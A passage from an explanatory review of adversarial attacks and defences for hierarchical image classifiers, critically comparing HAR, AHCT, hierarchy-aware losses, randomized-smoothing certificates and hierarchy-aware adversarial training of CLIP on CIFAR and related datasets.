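The networks train separately, either all with adversarial training or all with TRADES. The coarse network trains on every picture with only group names as labels, so an ordinary untargeted attack on it is a coarse attack. Each fine network trains only on pictures from its own group.

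The table compares HAR with a single network given the same kind of training. The subset contains 25 of CIFAR-100's classes. "Attacked" is coarse accuracy under the repeated targeted attack, and "unaltered" is fine accuracy without an attack. The budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm except in the last row, where it is 0.5 in the l-2 norm.

| Collection | Groups | Training | Attacked, single | Attacked, HAR | Unaltered, single | Unaltered, HAR |
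|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Adversarial | 72.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | TRADES | 79.8% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Subset | 5 | Adversarial | 42.2% | 52.3% | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| Subset | 5 | TRADES | 48.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | Adversarial | 24.6% | 25.8% | 58.6% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | TRADES | 30.0% | 29.2% | 57.1% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100, l-2 | 20 | Adversarial | 43.6% | 44.3% | 64.4% | 57.0% |

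Ma and colleagues' results are too weak to show that HAR significantly improves coarse robustness on the full CIFAR-100, although they conclude that it does so on both CIFAR collections. They attacked 1,000 pictures, so HAR's lead of 1.2 points with adversarial training is 12 pictures. When they used 200 attack steps instead of 20, the lead shrank to four pictures, and with TRADES it was one picture. In the l-2 norm, the lead after 50 steps was 11 pictures. Sampling error alone could shift any of these percentages by more than a point.

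HAR's lead on CIFAR-10 is much larger, at 7.5 points, but the table compares HAR, which is made of small ResNet10 networks, with a single ResNet34. In the same researchers' separate experiment on loss functions, a single adversarially trained ResNet10 kept 77.4 per cent under the targeted attack, 2.1 points less than HAR. Switching the ResNet34 from adversarial training to TRADES raised its coarse accuracy by 7.8 points, slightly more than HAR did, without any extra networks.

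There is no such check for the subset, where HAR gains most. The only network there is a ResNet50 trained on 12,500 pictures, which may be too few for a network that large.

HAR's main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100 its fine accuracy is about ten points below the single network's, and with adversarial training its coarse accuracy is also lower, at 66.2 per cent compared with 69.8. HAR also grows with the number of groups. CIFAR-100 needs 21 networks with 4.9 million parameters each, about 103 million in all, which is four times as many as one ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, HAR is smaller than the ResNet34, with 14.7 million parameters compared with 21.3 million. On the subset, its six networks of 4.9 million parameters come to 29.4 million, more than the ResNet50's 25.6 million, although Ma and colleagues say that HAR is the smaller model there too.

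### Attacking only the coarse network

An attacker who knows how HAR works can attack only the coarse network. Ma and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with a 20-step attack that targeted each wrong group in turn. With adversarial training, HAR's coarse accuracy was 30.0 per cent under this attack and 25.8 per cent under a 20-step attack on the whole of HAR. With TRADES, the figures were 29.4 and 29.2 per cent.

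The multiplication may explain why attacking the whole of HAR can work better. Suppose that after an attack on a picture of a cat, the coarse network still gives "cats" 0.8 and "vehicles" 0.17. If the cat network spreads its probability evenly over five breeds, each breed ends up with 0.16. If the vehicle network gives "minivan" a probability of 1, minivan ends up with 0.17 and wins, even though the coarse network was right. The vehicle network was not trained on cats, so it has not learned to spread its probability across vehicles when given a picture of one.

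More groups give an attacker more fine networks to use in this way. This could be one reason HAR's advantage nearly disappears when moving from the five-group subset to the full CIFAR-100, which has twenty groups. Poor fine networks for the subset's groups can't explain the change, because the full dataset contains the same groups with the same classes. The coarse task is also harder with twenty groups, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

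For HAR with ordinary training, the order was reversed. The attack on the coarse network reduced coarse accuracy to zero, while the attack on the whole model left 3.3 per cent even after 200 steps. So the attack on the whole model misses some pictures that can be pushed out of their group. A tester should run both attacks and count a picture as broken if either succeeds. This could only lower HAR's scores, and on CIFAR-100 a few extra successes would erase its lead.

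HAR's coarse network may also be less accurate because it is trained only on group names. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes evidence that networks often separate coarse classes better when trained on fine labels. HAR's results are mixed. With adversarial training, its coarse accuracy on unaltered pictures is lower than the single network's on CIFAR-100 but three points higher on the subset. Ma and colleagues did not try training the coarse network on fine labels and adding up the probabilities of the fine classes in each group.

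### Extra coarse outputs in one network

A single network can learn both fine and coarse labels if it has outputs for both. In augmented-heads coarse training, or AHCT, Alkhouri and colleagues add one output per group to the last layer. Each training picture then has two correct labels, each with a target probability of 0.5. For the Persian cat, these are "Persian cat" and "cats". The largest fine output gives the fine label, and the largest coarse output gives the coarse label. The extra outputs add at most 516 parameters to a CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million, and training takes no longer.

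The next table shows how AHCT changed GSR, the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes any error, and GCR, the same average for coarse errors. All sizes are in the l-2 norm.

| Collection | Groups | GSR, ordinary | GSR, AHCT | GCR, ordinary | GCR, AHCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | six animals; airplane, ship; car, truck | 0.149 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.396 |
| CIFAR-10 | airplane, bird; car, ship, truck; cat, dog; deer, frog, horse | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.244 |
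| CIFAR-10 | three groups by class number | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.171 | 0.241 |
| CIFAR-10 | four groups by class number | 0.149 | 0.202 | 0.168 | 0.220 |
| Fashion-MNIST | trousers, dress; footwear; the rest | 0.399 | 0.385 | 0.588 | 1.369 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirt, shirt; trousers, coat, bag; pullover, dress; footwear | 0.399 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.545 |
| Fashion-MNIST | three groups by class number | 0.399 | 0.415 | 0.424 | 0.710 |
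| Fashion-MNIST | four groups by class number | 0.399 | 0.390 | 0.421 | 0.443 |

GCR rises in every row, by 83 per cent in the first. For the Fashion-MNIST grouping by type of clothing, it more than doubles even though GSR falls slightly.

Alkhouri and colleagues also offer a theorem that AHCT can never lower the average GCR. Their proof compares the attacker's optimisation problems for an ordinary network and an AHCT network. In the first, the attacker has to make a fine class outside the group score highest. In the second, the attacker also has to make the matching coarse output the highest. Because the second problem has more conditions, they conclude that its smallest solution can't be smaller than the first's.

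But the two problems are about two different networks. Adding conditions is guaranteed not to lower the minimum only if the original conditions stay the same, and here they change because the networks are trained separately and produce different scores. Suppose the ordinary network first misclassifies a cat as a minivan at a distance of 2, while the AHCT network changes both its fine and its coarse label at a distance of 1. The proof doesn't rule this out, although under the theorem it can't happen on average. The proof shows only that, within one AHCT network, fooling both outputs takes at least as much perturbation as fooling the fine output alone.

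The definition of success also favours AHCT. Suppose a change of 0.3 switches the fine output to "minivan", but the coarse output stays "cats" until the change reaches 0.5. The published measure would record at least 0.5 for the AHCT network, but only 0.3 for an ordinary network that made the same fine error, because an ordinary network has only a fine label. Anyone who relies on the AHCT network's fine label would still get a coarse misclassification at 0.3.

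This rule may account for some of the rise in GCR. GSR gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't involve the coarse outputs, and it rises by 29 to 39 per cent on CIFAR-10. In five of the eight rows, GCR changes by about the same percentage as GSR, so the coarse gain there looks like part of a general gain, and the double requirement seems to add little. In the other three, including both groupings by meaning with three groups, GCR rises far more than GSR. The extra rise could come from better training or from the stricter success rule. Measuring the perturbation needed to move the fine label out of its group, regardless of the coarse output, would settle this, but the paper does not report it.

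The stricter rule makes sense for a system that raises an alarm whenever its two labels disagree. An attacker would then have to fool both outputs to cause an undetected error. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system could still trigger the alarm by fooling just one.

AHCT is not a substitute for adversarial training either. Even its best CIFAR-10 result, an average of 0.396, is below the l-2 budget of 0.5 that Ma and colleagues allow their attacker. The paper also doesn't give the accuracy of its AHCT networks on unaltered pictures, so we don't know whether the gain comes with lower accuracy, as it does with HAR.

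### Choosing the group first

A top-down classifier chooses a group first, then a fine class within it. A flat classifier chooses a fine class and looks up its group. Alkhouri attacked both kinds with convex programs and found the flat ones more robust. This seems to conflict with the results for HAR, which also has a coarse stage. Its designers found it more robust than a flat network.

HAR, however, multiplies the coarse and fine probabilities instead of committing to a group first, as a true top-down classifier does. This can overturn a correct coarse answer, as in the minivan example, but it can also correct a wrong one. Suppose the coarse network gives "vehicles" 0.55 and "cats" 0.45 for a photo of a Persian cat. A top-down classifier returns a vehicle. HAR still returns "Persian cat" if the cat network gives that class 0.95 and the vehicle network is split evenly between two classes,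 because 0.45 × 0.95 (about 0.43) is more than 0.55 × 0.5 (0.275).

Training could matter even more, because HAR's reported advantage depends on adversarial training. With ordinary training, the targeted attack reduces its coarse accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, as it does for a flat network. If the top-down classifiers also had ordinary training, their weakness would be expected. The results also measure different things, since HAR's scores are for fixed perturbation budgets, while convex programs of this kind look for small perturbations. HAR's lead is slight on CIFAR-100 and against a ResNet10 on CIFAR-10, so there may be little conflict to explain. A fair test would give all the networks adversarial training, keep the total number of parameters equal, and combine the same coarse and fine networks once by multiplication and once top-down.

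A top-down design does give the attacker a single coarse decision to aim at. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* chooses which pixels to change by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score of one label and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. If $a_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $k$ above, the basic rule is

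$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} \, R_k$$

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, so two units that contribute 3 and 1 to a score of 4 receive relevance 3 and 1. Repeating this rule layer by layer gives every pixel a share of the original score. The coarse and fine labels have separate maps of these shares, so the attacker can see which pixels matter to each stage. When the coarse stage of a top-down classifier fails, the classifier picks the fine class from the wrong group. The two labels still agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

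### Changing the loss or the training attack

Other defences keep one flat network and change how it trains. The simplest is to train on targeted attacks that aim at a random class outside the true group. Ma and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, compared with ordinary adversarial training, this raised coarse accuracy under untargeted attacks from 37.8 to 41.3 per cent but lowered it under the repeated targeted attack from 24.6 to 22.1 per cent. A random target is usually harder to reach than the nearest class outside the group, so the network probably trained on attacks that were too weak.

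They also added a penalty for coarse errors to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L = -\ln p_y - \ln \sum_{i \in S(y)} p_i$$

The second term is the group loss from the coarse attacks. The test used two ResNet10 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, one with each loss.

| Coarse accuracy | Cross-entropy | With group term |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| Untargeted attack on cross-entropy | 84.1% | 87.4% |
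| Untargeted attack on the full loss | 78.0% | 81.1% |
| Repeated targeted attack | 77.4% | 22.3% |

The new loss looks better in every row except the last. True fine robust accuracy cannot exceed true coarse robust accuracy, so for the second network it is at most 22.3 per cent. The untargeted attacks gave estimates of 38 to 40 per cent, so they must have missed many fine errors too. This suggests the network learned to make the gradient less useful to the attack used in training, instead of moving its decision boundaries away from the pictures. The group term may have encouraged this, because its gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident of the group.

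A hierarchy-aware loss that improves ordinary classification may not protect a network from attack. In the experiment above, the group term raised coarse accuracy on unaltered pictures by four points, but the network still failed under the targeted attack. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) reports that building the class hierarchy into cross-entropy gives better results than the standard loss across a range of networks and collections, with larger gains for deeper and more irregular hierarchies, but it does not present its loss as a defence.

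One defence concentrates on similar classes instead. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, start from the fact that untargeted attacks tend to push pictures towards similar classes. Their network scales its features and class templates so that each logit is a constant $s$ times $\cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the picture's features and the template of class $i$. During training, they multiply the true logit by $g_y$ and every other logit by $g_j$:

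$$g_y = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta, \qquad g_j = \cos\theta_j + \beta$$

The small constant $\beta$ keeps the factors from reaching zero. In an invented example, $s$ is 10, $\beta$ is 0.2, and the cosines are 0.8 for Persian, 0.6 for Siamese and 0.1 for minivan. The logits 8, 6 and 1 become 3.2, 4.8 and 0.3, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.79. The network already classifies the picture correctly, but training continues to push the Persian and Siamese classes apart. The minivan class has less effect because its factor is small.

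On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack made an ordinarily trained network label more than 40 per cent of dog pictures as cats, and Hou and colleagues report 30.6 per cent for a network trained with their method. Much of this drop could come from adversarial training alone, which reduces errors of every kind. The errors that remain could even be more concentrated on cats. For example, if half the dogs kept their correct label, 61 per cent of the misclassified dogs would be labelled as cats.

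If all animals form one group, calling a dog a cat is a within-group error. Reducing such errors improves fine robust accuracy but doesn't necessarily improve coarse robust accuracy, and giving dissimilar classes less weight might weaken the boundaries between groups. Someone who cares only about coarse errors would give more weight to whichever classes outside the image's group are easiest for an attack to reach.

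### Guarantees against costly errors

The evidence for all the defences so far is that attacks on them have failed, but a better attack may succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can cause a given error. Zhang and Evans trained networks to be certifiable against the errors that a cost matrix marks as harmful, but Xin and colleagues say that this approach can't certify deep networks under large perturbations. They instead use randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

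Let $h_k$ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the label $k$, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the most common label is the true class $y$, it can't change within the l-2 radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_y) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k \neq y} h_k\Big)\right)$$

Xin and colleagues replace the strongest wrong class with the strongest costly one. If only errors outside the group have a cost, this gives

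$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_y) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k \notin S(y)} h_k\Big)\right)$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of an image "Persian cat" with probability 0.60, "Siamese cat" with 0.35, "minivan" with 0.04 and "speed sign" with 0.01. The ordinary radius is 0.16, because the probabilities of the two cat labels are close. The group radius is 0.50, so no change smaller than 0.50 can make the smoothed classifier return "minivan" or "speed sign".

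A system that needs only the coarse label can get a larger radius by counting votes for groups, because splitting the cat votes between breeds makes the coarse label look less secure than it is. "Cats" then has a probability of 0.95 and "vehicles" 0.04. The ordinary formula still applies, since this amounts to smoothing a classifier that returns group names, and it gives a radius of 0.85.

The group radius is larger than the ordinary radius only when the strongest wrong class belongs to the true group. This should happen often for dogs in ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, most errors under untargeted PGD fall outside the true group, even on an ordinarily trained network, so the two radii would probably be equal for many pictures.

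No one can compute $h_k$ exactly, so Xin and colleagues estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies of the image. They use cautious bounds, a lower one for the leading class and upper ones for the classes that would be serious mistakes. They also compute the ordinary radius and report whichever is larger. If neither is positive, the method gives no answer. Because the estimate relies on sampling, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and certifying each image takes many passes through the network.

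They also train networks to enlarge these radii for the costly errors. Their best version targets the margin between the true class and the costly classes. They report that it clearly improves certified robustness against those errors while mostly preserving overall accuracy. The paper, which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2025, includes tests on medical images.

These certificates are for the l-2 norm and do not carry over easily to the l-infinity budgets used in most of the attack experiments. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a change with an l-2 norm of 1.74, which a certified radius of 0.5 would not cover.

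Where only one kind of error matters, a classifier can have a cheaper guarantee. AIhub's *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) considers tasks with two classes, one of which an attacker wants to escape, as a spammer wants to escape the label "spam". The method uses a network whose score for the sensitive class is a convex function of certain features. A convex function never falls below its tangent. In the simplest case, where the features are the pixels themselves, a positive score $g(x)$ must stay positive for every change smaller than

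$$\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}$$

If the score is 5 and the gradient has length 10, the picture is safe up to a distance of 0.5, and the calculation needs no noisy copies of the picture. A car could in principle use such a classifier to separate pedestrians from everything else, but the guarantee applies in only one direction, so an attacker might still make an empty road look like a pedestrian. The design would also not work for twenty groups that all need protection.

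### Label hierarchies in vision-language models

In work accepted for a 2026 computer vision conference, Dong and colleagues use the label hierarchy in the adversarial training of CLIP. They first tested three earlier methods that fine-tune CLIP on attacks against fine classes, and all three did poorly against attacks on the parent class one level up. Images made to cause parent-class errors also caused fine-class errors at a considerable rate, which rose with the attack budget.

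One method trains on attacks against every level of the hierarchy at once. It uses CLIP's text network to turn the name of each class and parent class into a list of numbers. No picture shows "canine" in general, so the method represents that parent class by averaging the features of wolf and dog pictures. It places these features in a hyperbolic space, a curved space that can hold a branching tree with little distortion. General categories lie near the centre and specific ones near the edge.

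During training, the attack maximises a weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses at all levels. In a hierarchy whose levels run from 0 for the fine classes to $L$ for the root, level $l$ has the weight

$$\omega_l = 1 - \frac{l}{L+1}$$

If $L$ is 3, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the fine classes still matter most. The attack may alter the image's pixels and the numbers that represent the class name. For ImageNet, the hierarchy comes from WordNet. For datasets without a hierarchy, the researchers asked ChatGPT for parent classes and checked the answers by hand. They report better results than earlier methods on 15 datasets.

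The weakness they found in earlier methods seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that adversarial training on fine classes also improved coarse robustness. The results probably differ because CLIP scores the parent's name separately, so it can be less accurate on parent classes than on fine ones. Testing the earlier methods with the parent looked up from the predicted fine class would show how much of their weakness comes from training on fine classes and how much from the way CLIP predicts the parent.
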